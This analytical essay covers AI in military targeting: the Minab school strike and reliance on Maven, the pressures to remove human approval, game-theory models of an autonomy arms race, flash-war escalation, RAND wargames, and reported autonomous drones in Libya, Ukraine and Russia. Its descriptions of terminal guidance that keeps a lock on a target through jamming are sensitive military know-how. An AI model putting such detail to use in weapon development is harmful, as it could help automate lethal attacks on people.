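For months there was little evidence about whether AI had played any part in the Minab school strike. Central Command declined to comment on this in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published the same month, blamed people. In July, CNN's sources said that repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence had been ignored, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

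NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises the fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and a satellite picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 some analysts noticed the changes and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. When the government ordered an overwhelming opening assault, planners had less time to finalise their targets. The site was entered into Maven with its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

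Some staff at Central Command had apparently expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Such a review was not required, and cuts had reduced Central Command's team for this work from ten people to one.

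This is reasonably good evidence that reliance on AI helped an old mistake get through, but not that AI made the mistake or chose the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* draws the same distinction. People had mislabelled the site, and would have done so without Maven, so Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's can both be right. The claim about over-reliance still rests on anonymous descriptions of an internal inquiry, and in October Pentagon officials planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

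It is harder to say whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. The wrong label had survived for years without AI, though nobody was about to attack the site during those years. The truth was easy to find before the attack, since the school had a website and a long public presence online, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. An analyst with an hour and a recent photograph would very likely have noticed a playground. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced hours of work to minutes. That speed need not be harmful, but nobody seems to have used any of the time saved to look at the site again.

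The failure to check also has legal consequences. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. It held that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. An officer can't meet this duty to verify by assuming that the software has checked the target.

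### When review helps

Unlike the Patriot crew, the planners of the Minab strike could largely choose how long they had. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste over pre-planned targets is different from haste under attack, especially when a government has chosen to start the operation. A country that decides when its war begins can review its target list first, or strike fewer places on the first day.

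Extra time helps a reviewer little if she spends it rereading the software's own file. She needs information that the software did not use. A voice link to a headquarters that knew which aircraft were returning could have given the Patriot crew such information, and a current satellite image could have given it to the Minab planners. The Cove proposes that a legal officer ask before each strike whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". It also proposes a second approver for riskier strikes, but a second approver would add little if both looked at the same screen.

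Software can supply some of the independent information. Bloomberg News reports that targeting experts have suggested automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, which would alert a person to anomalies. After Minab, Palantir reportedly changed its product to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. These checks could be valuable because fatigue doesn't affect a computer's comparisons, but they could also give staff a new reason to assume that someone else has checked.

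The reviewer must also be free to refuse a strike. A formal right to refuse does little if her commander expects a thousand strikes by the next morning, or if she will be in trouble for losing a real target but not for approving a false one. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, but they had been trained to trust the system and engage early.

Rejecting flags at random would not make the list more accurate either. If a reviewer in the screening example rejected half of all flags this way, 900 combatants and 2,450 civilians would remain, and civilians would still make up 73% of the list. Her rejections make the list more accurate only if she has the time and information to tell combatants from civilians.

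An army could test whether its reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons among the X-ray images and counting how many the screeners spot. A targeting staff could likewise slip known schools and clinics, labelled as barracks, into its exercises, with the same deadlines and screens as in war. If reviewers approved most of them as targets, the army would know before a campaign that human review was not catching mistakes.

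## What happens when an adversary automates

A reviewer who takes ten minutes to check a target is useful only if the enemy's actions allow that much time. Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only when events move too fast for people to react, but that it might face a competitor more willing to delegate. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) argues that this kind of competition will push people out of the decision to attack.

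### Speed, jamming and too few operators

Three pressures make human approval costly. More staff or a better radio would relieve some of them but not others.

Speed is the best-known advantage of automating. Human approval takes time because the picture has to reach the operator, who has to understand it and send back an answer. Speed can matter even when there is time to think, since the side that shoots second may not get to shoot at all. Altmann and Sauer expect a drone that doesn't wait for its operator's answer to have a clear advantage over one that does. A better communications link shortens the transmission but not the time the operator needs to think. More staff help when many targets arrive at once, because people can work in parallel, but not against a single missile that arrives before anyone could react.

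Jamming prevents a human operator from approving an attack at all. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* therefore argues that the American defence of Taiwan needs fully autonomous weapons, which can complete their missions where communication is impossible. Drone crews in Ukraine already face heavy jamming. Adding operators doesn't help if none of them can reach the drone, but a link that resists jamming solves the problem for as long as it works. Altmann and Sauer mention chains of line-of-sight connections, which need not give away a drone's position. They add that operating without a link protects a drone even better against jamming and hijacking, and that radio silence makes it harder to detect.

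The third pressure is a shortage of people. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that 10,000 drones at the front need 10,000 people to fly them, whereas one person could launch an autonomous swarm of 100. More staff would relieve this pressure, and a better communications link would let people far from the front share the work.

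But much of an operator's work is flying and searching, and software can do both while a person still approves each strike. Suppose each drone finds a possible target every twenty minutes, and the operator needs one minute to judge it. Judging the targets from ten drones would then take half her time. A shortage of pilots is therefore a good reason to automate the flying, but not to remove human approval, unless possible targets appear faster than people can judge them.

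### Forty drones in a minute

Suppose forty attack drones come within range of an air-defence battery over sixty seconds. The battery has enough interceptors for all of them. Two operators are on duty, and each needs ten seconds to approve an engagement, so together they can approve twelve in that minute. The battery does not fire at the other 28 drones.

To approve engagements against all forty drones one by one, the battery would need seven operators (40 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 6.7). The attacker can offset each additional operator by sending six more drones, which are probably easier to obtain than a trained officer. The two operators could instead cut each approval to three seconds, but that is barely enough time to read a label.

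One operator can also approve the whole wave at once. The operator looks at the radar picture for ten seconds, sees many small objects approaching from the enemy's side at drone speed, and authorizes the battery to fire on all of them. No drone then gets through for lack of approval, though some still will because interceptors miss.

In return, she gives up the chance to judge each object, and one of the forty may be a returning friendly reconnaissance drone. Once operators approve the whole wave, the battery fires even at objects nobody has looked at, which would have survived if each shot needed approval. This matters much more near an airport than over an empty sea, where it matters little.

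Her order also has to cover drones that are not yet on the screen. Under the American definition, the battery remains semi-autonomous if the order covers only objects the radar is already tracking, because those are a specific target group. Extending the order to whatever enters the sector in the next minute makes the battery an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop.

The two operators still have 110 seconds of working time between them. They could spend ten seconds on each of the eleven objects that least resemble the rest, such as one flying higher or slower, and remove any friendly ones from the list before the battery reaches them. This would restore some of the lost judgment where it is most useful. It would not save a friendly aircraft that looks just like a threat, as the Tornado did in 2003.

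### A choice between two states

Whether a state must automate when its rival does depends on how much either would gain by automating alone. Suppose states A and B each choose whether to keep human approval. In the table, higher numbers are better, and *x* is what a state gets if it automates while the other does not.

| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets *x* |
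| A automates | A gets *x*, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If *x* is 4, A does better by automating, whether or not B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps human approval, and 1 instead of 0 if B automates. The same is true for B, so both automate and get 1, although both would get 3 if both kept human approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising not to automate doesn't help by itself, because each state would gain by breaking the promise.

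When *x* is 2, A should still automate if it expects B to do so. But if B keeps approval, A prefers to keep it too, because 3 is better than 2. Mutual restraint is then stable if each state trusts the other enough. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping approval. On average, A gets 3*p* if it keeps approval and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it automates. Keeping approval is better when *p* is more than one half.

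For any *x* below 3, the same calculation requires *p* to exceed 1/(4 − *x*). If *x* is 2.5, A has to be more than two-thirds sure of B. As *x* approaches 3, A has to be almost certain.

Close-in defence against missiles looks most like the case where *x* is 4. A ship that waits for approval may sink, so each navy automates regardless of what the other does. But a payoff of 1 is too low when both automate, because a gun that shoots down only missiles does not threaten the other side and may make an attack less tempting. Neither navy has much reason to regret automating. This is less true of defensive systems that fire at crewed aircraft or automatically attack the source of incoming fire. Altmann and Sauer note that the second kind blurs the line between defence and attack.

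The lower value of *x* usually fits attack better, at least before a war. An attacker can choose the moment and often wait for a person to look, so it gains less by automating alone. Doing so also risks hitting the wrong target and starting a war that nobody wanted.

Jamming can change this once a war is under way. If most drones that need approval crash and most drones that don't need it hit something, *x* will rise above 3 and restraint is unlikely to last. Altmann and Sauer fear that swarms could have a similar effect even in peacetime. Swarms are cheap, put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, and are hard to defend against because they can strike from many directions at once. These features give each side a reason to attack first. Both sides would then automate and be less safe.

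### When automatic systems react to each other

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which two states have swarms close to each other. The control software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because the enemy may destroy a swarm that waits. The software might mistake sun glint for the flame of a rocket, or react to a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction. If it counterattacks, the other swarm responds to a real attack, and fighting begins although neither government chose it.

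This can happen even if each side's rule looks reasonable. Suppose A's software answers any approaching group of drones with a group 20% larger, and B's answers with one 10% larger. Each exchange, in which both sides respond once, multiplies the number of drones by 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. If a patrol of ten drones strays over the line, ten exchanges would lead to a force of about 160. At five seconds per response, that would take less than two minutes.

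If B's software responded at only 75% of the level it detected, the factor would be 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, and the confrontation would fade. The outcome depends on the product of the two rules' multipliers, and A's engineers can test only their own rule. The digital-rights group EFF considers the interactions between deployed military systems impossible to model, and Altmann and Sauer make the same point about swarms.

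Scharre compares the danger to a "flash crash" in the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed suddenly, and high-speed trading by computers played an essential part. Circuit breakers, which automatically suspend trading when prices move too fast, stopped the fall. Scharre points out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safe. Altmann and Sauer explain that this is because no authority stands above states to enforce a common rule, as one does above the traders on an exchange. They also give a less serious example from 2011, when the pricing algorithms of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other and drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed.

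The comparison is limited because a drone has to fly to its target, whereas share prices can fall as fast as computers can trade. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs twelve minutes to cover twenty kilometres, which is enough time for a telephone call. Scharre himself says that such physical constraints would remain. A flash war is therefore most plausible where forces are already within seconds of each other, such as warships that shadow one another during a dispute. It also requires automatic systems on both sides, as Altmann and Sauer accept.

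Having time to check warnings of attack mattered during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both received false warnings of nuclear attack, but missiles took ten to thirty minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so people could check them. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radars had detected nothing, so he reported a malfunction.

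Scharre doubts that an automated system would have questioned its own warning. He adds that a commander can tell people to defend themselves without starting a war and trust them to work out what that means. Some do this badly, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, but their mistake was limited to one ship. A fault in a fleet's software could cause the same mistake on every ship at once.

CNAS (2021), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, warned that if combat becomes too fast for people to follow, governments could lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war. Even after agreeing to a ceasefire, a government would have to reach every weapon operating without a communications link, or wait for those weapons to run out of fuel.

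### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which the American research institute RAND tested some of these fears. The game is set in a future where China is the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all of them have autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves.

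1. Japan and the United States exercised near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
2. China's artificial intelligence sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
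4. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft.
5. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard. These were the first deaths.
6. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets, which withdrew with some damage and casualties.

China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". She said the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

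RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but it is hard to find a step in the published sequence that happened too fast for a person to stop. Other causes are easier to see. The Americans did not understand a plan that a machine had made, and China may have thought that destroying unmanned ships and aircraft carried little risk because nobody died. The side that mostly kept humans in charge made the decision that killed the first people.

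RAND also drew the lesson that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces at the front are unmanned, because people have time to reconsider and a lost drone creates less pressure to retaliate. It is most likely when machines decide and people are at the front. In the game, Japan and the United States were close to the first combination and China to the second. But the safer approach left the allies passive, while China largely decided when to escalate. If this holds generally, a state that keeps people in charge gives up some of the initiative even when its weapons are as good as its enemy's.

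One game is weak evidence for a general rule. Its outcome depended on who played, and different players might have ignored the destroyer or stopped after losing the cargo ship. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. Later studies were designed to allow better comparisons. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran crisis games as a randomised trial, and *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had 107 national-security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis to compare them with language models. Even many such games could not measure how two real weapons would interact, because that depends on software that rival states keep secret.

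### Reasons to hold back

The military advantage may be smaller than the argument from speed implies. In the saturation example, automatic fire helped only because the battery had enough interceptors. If it had had only twelve, two operators could have approved every shot. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) says that exaggerated forecasts have had too much influence on the debate about artificial intelligence in war. Scharre thinks that full automation of large battles could take decades, mostly because armed forces are slow to change how they buy weapons and fight. Any lead may also be brief. Altmann and Sauer point out that rivals can easily copy software or steal it through a computer network.

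These are good reasons to doubt that a state must automate everything soon, but they are less reassuring about particular tasks. Jamming already gives armies a reason to automate the last part of a drone's flight, and they can do that without reorganising.

Unreliable weapons can also harm the side that uses them. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examines the risk of catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. Altmann and Sauer cite it on the danger that such weapons could kill their own side's soldiers faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armies a selfish reason to keep people involved in targeting decisions.

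The two-state game can include the risk of failure. Suppose automating alone is worth 4 if the weapons work and −2 if they fail badly, and the other payoffs stay the same. If the chance of failure is one in three, automating alone is worth 4 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2 on average, and mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual restraint is stable whenever the chance of failure is above one in six, because automating alone is then worth less than 3.

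The government's decision, however, depends on its own estimate of the chance of failure. If it believes the chance is one in ten, automating alone seems to be worth 3.4, and it will go ahead even if the real chance is one in three. Fear of a rival makes underestimating the risk more likely. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) denies that there is an arms race in artificial intelligence, but warns that believing in one could lead states to cut corners on testing. Scharre had argued in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that rushing to deploy unsafe systems endangers a country as much as its opponents. Unreliability therefore encourages restraint most among armies that test honestly and publish some of their failures.

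States can also make their restraint conditional. Suppose *x* is 4 but A and B face the same choice every year, and each will automate for good if the other does. A state that breaks the arrangement gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. This isn't worth it if the state values each year at least a third as much as the one before. So restraint is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if the states expect to deal with each other for a long time. But the threat works only if the other state notices the breach and can still respond, which it can't do if it has lost the war in the first week.

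Conditional restraint could also apply to behaviour in a crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution helped to develop a tabletop game, described by Breaking Defense, in which American and Chinese forces with large numbers of unmanned vessels and aircraft confronted each other in the South China Sea. The game revealed gaps in the rules for avoiding incidents between them. Agreed rules about distance and warning signals would benefit both navies, since neither wants a collision between two drones to start a war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes military circuit breakers modelled on those of the stock market.

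A state could install a circuit breaker in its own weapons without waiting for an agreement. When B's software answered with fewer drones than it saw, the confrontation faded even though A had changed nothing. But an enemy who knows that a battery stops for human review after twelve shots can exploit the pause by sending forty drones. A pause is much better suited to patrol drones near a border, which have little to defend, than to a ship under missile attack.

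Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading powers to limit encounters between swarms and exclude targets such as nuclear weapons, but they think states would refuse to give up so much military capability. They prefer a full ban. Sauer (2021) also argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. Still, for two countries that both see a danger to their own survival, a narrow agreement about nuclear forces seems easier to reach than a ban, because they would give up less military capability.

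### Checking what software does

Arms control has often relied on counting. Inspectors can count or measure missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't. Altmann and Sauer suggest that the difference could be a single checkbox on the operator's screen. No state would let a rival read its weapons' software, and even if one did, it could change the software within minutes after the inspectors left.

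Hardware can sometimes show that human approval is missing. If a drone has no radio receiver and no cable, nobody can approve its attack after launch. If it has either, an inspector learns only that approval is possible. The number of operators is a similar clue. A unit with ten operators for a thousand attack drones probably does not intend to approve every strike, but a unit with a thousand operators could still let the drones attack without their approval.

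Secret software also makes military strength harder to judge. Scharre points out that a government can count its rival's tanks and aircraft, but has almost no way to learn whose swarm has the better algorithm except by fighting. If both governments think theirs is better, they are more likely to fight a war that one of them would have avoided had it known its algorithm was worse.

Altmann and Sauer propose checking for human control after an attack instead of before it. Each weapon system would carry a "glass box", a recorder of known design that stores all data passing between the weapon and its operators. The state would keep this record. At the moment of the order to engage, the box would also store the time and a hash, a short code calculated from the record, which would differ if anyone altered the record. If another country alleged an illegal autonomous attack, the accused state would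 give the encrypted record to an international monitoring body, which could recalculate the hash and check it against the stored one.

Examining the record of an attack could reveal that an operator never gave an order or that somebody edited the record later, but not whether an operator who pressed the button understood what she saw. Attacks by loitering munitions are harder to check because the munitions destroy themselves, and a jammed one cannot send back its last data. The control station's record would then end when the link failed. It would show that nobody approved an attack after that point, but not whether the munition was still flying towards a target that a person had already chosen.

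Records of past attacks also do little to reassure a government that must decide before a war whether to trust its rival, except by making the rival more reluctant to cheat. Limits on visible behaviour are easier to check before that decision. For example, radar can show whether a swarm has come within fifty kilometres of a border, regardless of what its software would do there.

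## Autonomy in combat in Libya, Ukraine and Russia

The "glass box" that Altmann and Sauer propose would record whether an operator ordered an attack. Without one, anyone who wants to know whether a person chose the target must infer it from wreckage, video and statements by people who often favor one side in the war.

Evidence about a drone's radio or software doesn't establish who chose its target unless it also shows what the operators told the drone to attack. A drone without a radio may be flying towards a building that a person picked, and a pilot may have steered a drone the whole way even though its software can pick targets.

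### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 several news outlets reported that a drone in Libya might have been the first to hunt people down by itself. The drone, the Kargu-2, is a small quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It dives at its target and explodes. It can fly under manual control or steer itself by machine vision.

In its final report, the UN panel that monitors sanctions on Libya described fighting near Tripoli in March 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government routed troops loyal to the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. The report reached the Security Council with the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya*, and the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage. The panel wrote that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely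 engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

The words about programming describe how the weapons were set up, but they do not establish that any Kargu-2 attacked in that way, since a drone that can work without a link may still have one. The word "or" also leaves open the possibility that piloted drones did the hunting, and "remotely engaged" would naturally describe a pilot at a distance. The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so the weapon's arrival in Libya mattered more than the mode its users had chosen.

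The panel wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from continual harassment by both kinds of weapon, but it did not attribute any death to the Kargu-2. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the report did not specify whether anyone had been killed.

STM denied that its Kargu-2 drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The company had previously claimed that the drone used "machine learning" and "real-time image processing" against its targets, as KPBS (2021) reported. Like Samsung with its sentry gun, STM has an obvious interest in the denial. But its advertising doesn't contradict the denial, because a drone can use image processing only to follow a target that an operator has picked. The Libyan case shows that a UN panel believed the capability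 was present on the battlefield, but it is poor evidence that anyone used it.

### How terminal guidance holds a target

In Ukraine, the most common form of autonomy begins after a person has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who works at CSIS, describes several systems of this kind in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). One is a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, a camera and small computer that costs $50 to $100 and fits on an ordinary first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through a video feed. An attack with such a module goes roughly like this:

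1. The pilot flies to the area, searches it by video and finds, say, a truck.
2. She flips a switch. The software draws a red square around the truck and takes over the controls.
3. In each new video frame, one algorithm finds the truck again and measures how far it has moved in the picture, while a neural network redraws its outline.
4. Another algorithm steers the drone to keep the truck in its path until the two collide.

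After a drone switches to terminal guidance, it doesn't need a radio link. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A piloted drone loses its video at the edge of the jammed area, but one with terminal guidance can lock on to its target from outside and fly the last 300 metres by itself, which takes about eleven seconds at 100 kilometres an hour.

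Some systems also help the drone cross jammed areas on the way to its target. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used in Ukraine, has a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone is clear of the jamming and the pilot can resume the search. If the pilot still has a link during the final dive, she can adjust the drone's course slightly towards a thinner part of the armour.

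A weapon that attacks an object selected by an operator is semi-autonomous. In November 2025, for example, a Ukrainian drone struck what was probably a Russian tank. According to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), an operator selected the target, the link failed, and the drone guided itself through the last stage. Without a link, the drone relies on its tracking software to hit the right target. If the target is a truck and another truck drives in front of it, the software may follow the wrong one, and nobody can correct it.

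Russia also has attack drones that follow a target after an operator locks on to it. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes one called the Molniya, a winged drone made of foam and plywood whose first version cost about $300. Its software follows a moving object that stands out from the background but doesn't classify it as a tank or a bus, so only the operator judges what is being attacked. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the second version in September 2025.

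Outsiders can struggle to tell whether software or a skilled pilot guided a weapon's final approach. The makers of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, said it had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, and their account suggested that software had guided the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

### What the hit rates rest on

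The best-known figures on how well terminal guidance works come from Bondar's 2025 study, which puts the success rate of strikes at 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) highlighted a related claim, that autonomous navigation lets an army use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

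These figures are consistent. If each drone has a 12% chance of hitting, an army needs about eight on average for one hit, and at 75% it needs 1.3. But the figures come from the same interviews, so one does not confirm the other. Bondar spoke to Ukrainian military organisations and to companies, and several of them agreed on the numbers, but some of the companies sell the guidance. The study gives no count of launches and hits.

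The size of the improvement depends heavily on the skill of the pilot who would otherwise fly the drone. Elsewhere in the study, operators say that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports an increase from the higher range to about 80%. Guidance might therefore multiply a novice's hit rate by five or more and roughly double an expert's. Bondar's summary that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed fits only the upper end of her baseline.

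The interviewees' hit rates for guided and ordinary drones may also not be comparable. Terminal guidance starts once the drone has the target in view, and many drones never get that far. Suppose an army launches 100 guided drones, loses 40 on the way, and hits with 45 of the other 60. The hit rate is 75% of the drones that locked on, but 45% of all launches. The interviewees may have used the first measure for guided drones and the second for ordinary ones. Guided drones may also have had easier targets, since the systems work best against large objects such as tanks. In the study, a "hit" means landing within a reasonable radius, not on a chosen spot.

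Some improvement is still very likely, because AI guidance addresses a known cause of failure and both armies keep buying it. Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's total. In September 2026 its defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. However, the number of successful strikes would also have risen tenfold if units had flown ten times as many guided drones with no change in accuracy. None of these figures measures how often operators locked on to the wrong target.

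### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with small drones smuggled into Russia on lorries. President Zelensky said that the attack involved 117 drones and as many operators. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, though satellite pictures showed far fewer destroyed.

The operators flew the drones remotely by video. The SBU later said that some drones lost their signal and that software then continued the mission along a planned route, towards targets that people had already designated. The agency had reportedly trained the software on old Soviet bombers in a museum to recognise each type's weak points.

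By the SBU's account, the drones did some of the navigating and steering, and people chose the targets months ahead. The published videos support what the SBU says about the operators' role, because they show aircraft through the pilots' cameras. They can't show what the drones did after losing contact, since a drone without a link sends no video, so the SBU's account is the only source for that part. Spiderweb was closer to terminal guidance at a very long distance than to the milestone for autonomous weapons it is sometimes called. The targets also made the task unusually easy, because a parked strategic bomber is large and military by nature, and no civilian vehicle looks like one.

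### From following a target to searching for one

A drone that can follow a chosen target needs only a few software changes to find its own. It needs a detector that recognises classes of object, a rule for choosing among the objects it detects, and permission to lock on without the pilot's switch. The detectors were already in use by 2025. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that picks out tanks, artillery, lorries, civilian cars and infantry from a kilometre away. Bondar reports the company's claim that the module can load a mission to find and attack targets within a given zone without communication, but the study as a whole concluded that people still made the decisions to engage.

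In the Ukrainian defence ministry's tests of September 2026, a drone had to detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, lock on and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry says that a human decides whether to use the technology, but this could mean either approving a particular vehicle as the target or only switching the function on.

The comments of a specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* are similarly ambiguous. He expects the operator to remain necessary for years, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone might go wrong and endanger civilians or friendly troops. Yet he says the operator's job is to guide the drone to an area, where it may then search for and identify a target on its own. Under the American and ICRC definitions, a drone that then attacked what it found would be an autonomous weapon, even though an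 operator had flown it most of the way.

The Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist in June 2026 about an early use of autonomous attack drones, according to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA (2026). He said that in a trial near Bakhmut about two years earlier, drones lost contact with their operators on entering an assigned area, searched it and attacked what they found. By his account, people later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there.

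Kokhanovskyy's account is direct testimony that software chose targets, and it is unusual in coming from the side that used the weapon. But he develops drones and may gain from being first. It is also unclear what else had been firing at the same ground, since Bakhmut was among the most heavily shelled places of the war. The date is uncertain because the account places the trial during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the main one near Bakhmut was in 2023. Holovne v Ukraini (2026), another Ukrainian site, is rightly cautious, saying only that the drones "may" have killed people.

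### What investigators found in the V2U

The V2U is a winged Russian loitering munition with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian military intelligence first spotted it at a military show in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known use in combat was in the Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

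The agency published its findings that June. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported that the agency described the ability "to autonomously search for and select targets" as the drone's key feature. The wreckage contained a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer powerful enough to analyse video on board. The drone navigates by comparing the ground below with stored photographs, so satellite jamming has little effect on it. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that such hardware could support autonomous targeting if the models on it are well trained. The drone could also use the same camera and computer only to navigate, so the hardware alone does not show that it selects targets autonomously.

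Operators could also fly early V2Us manually over the mobile network, using a Ukrainian SIM card in the drone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*. Bondar reports that the drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had mobile modems, whereas those intercepted in October and November had no communication equipment.

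The missing modem is the strongest evidence that nobody controls the V2U during an attack, because a person can't approve or abort an attack by a drone that has no receiver. It doesn't by itself prove that the drone selects its own targets, since the drone could use its camera to find a landmark and then dive at a point a planner had marked. The claim that it selects targets relies on Ukrainian analysis of its software, which reportedly includes YOLOv5, a freely available program for finding objects in pictures. A drone would have less need for that program if it only had to reach a marked point.

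Bondar also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. She takes this as a sign that the drones had decided as a group. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted one or two months later still had modems, so an operator who saw the vehicles on video might have redirected the seven drones. She also suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but says this inference is unconfirmed.

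In a 2025 interview with Scott Nover, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine. By April 2026 she had concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. That level of confidence seems about right for the drones without modems.

The evidence of autonomy is weaker for another Russian weapon, the Shahed MS001. A Ukrainian officer called it a "digital predator" that picks its own targets, but TechSpot lists a radio modem among the parts in its wreckage, so an operator may have been able to intervene.

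### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is from 6 July 2026, when about six small winged drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, three of whom died.

Hindustan Times gives a full account of the New York Times investigation into the attack. The drones sent no radio signals and had no antennas for reaching an operator. Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson Orin module in two of them. The module was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain pictures used for navigation and the code that specified what the drone had learned to attack. The likely target was the station's propane tanks. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) adds that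 the investigators examined wreckage from several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets software choose the final target.

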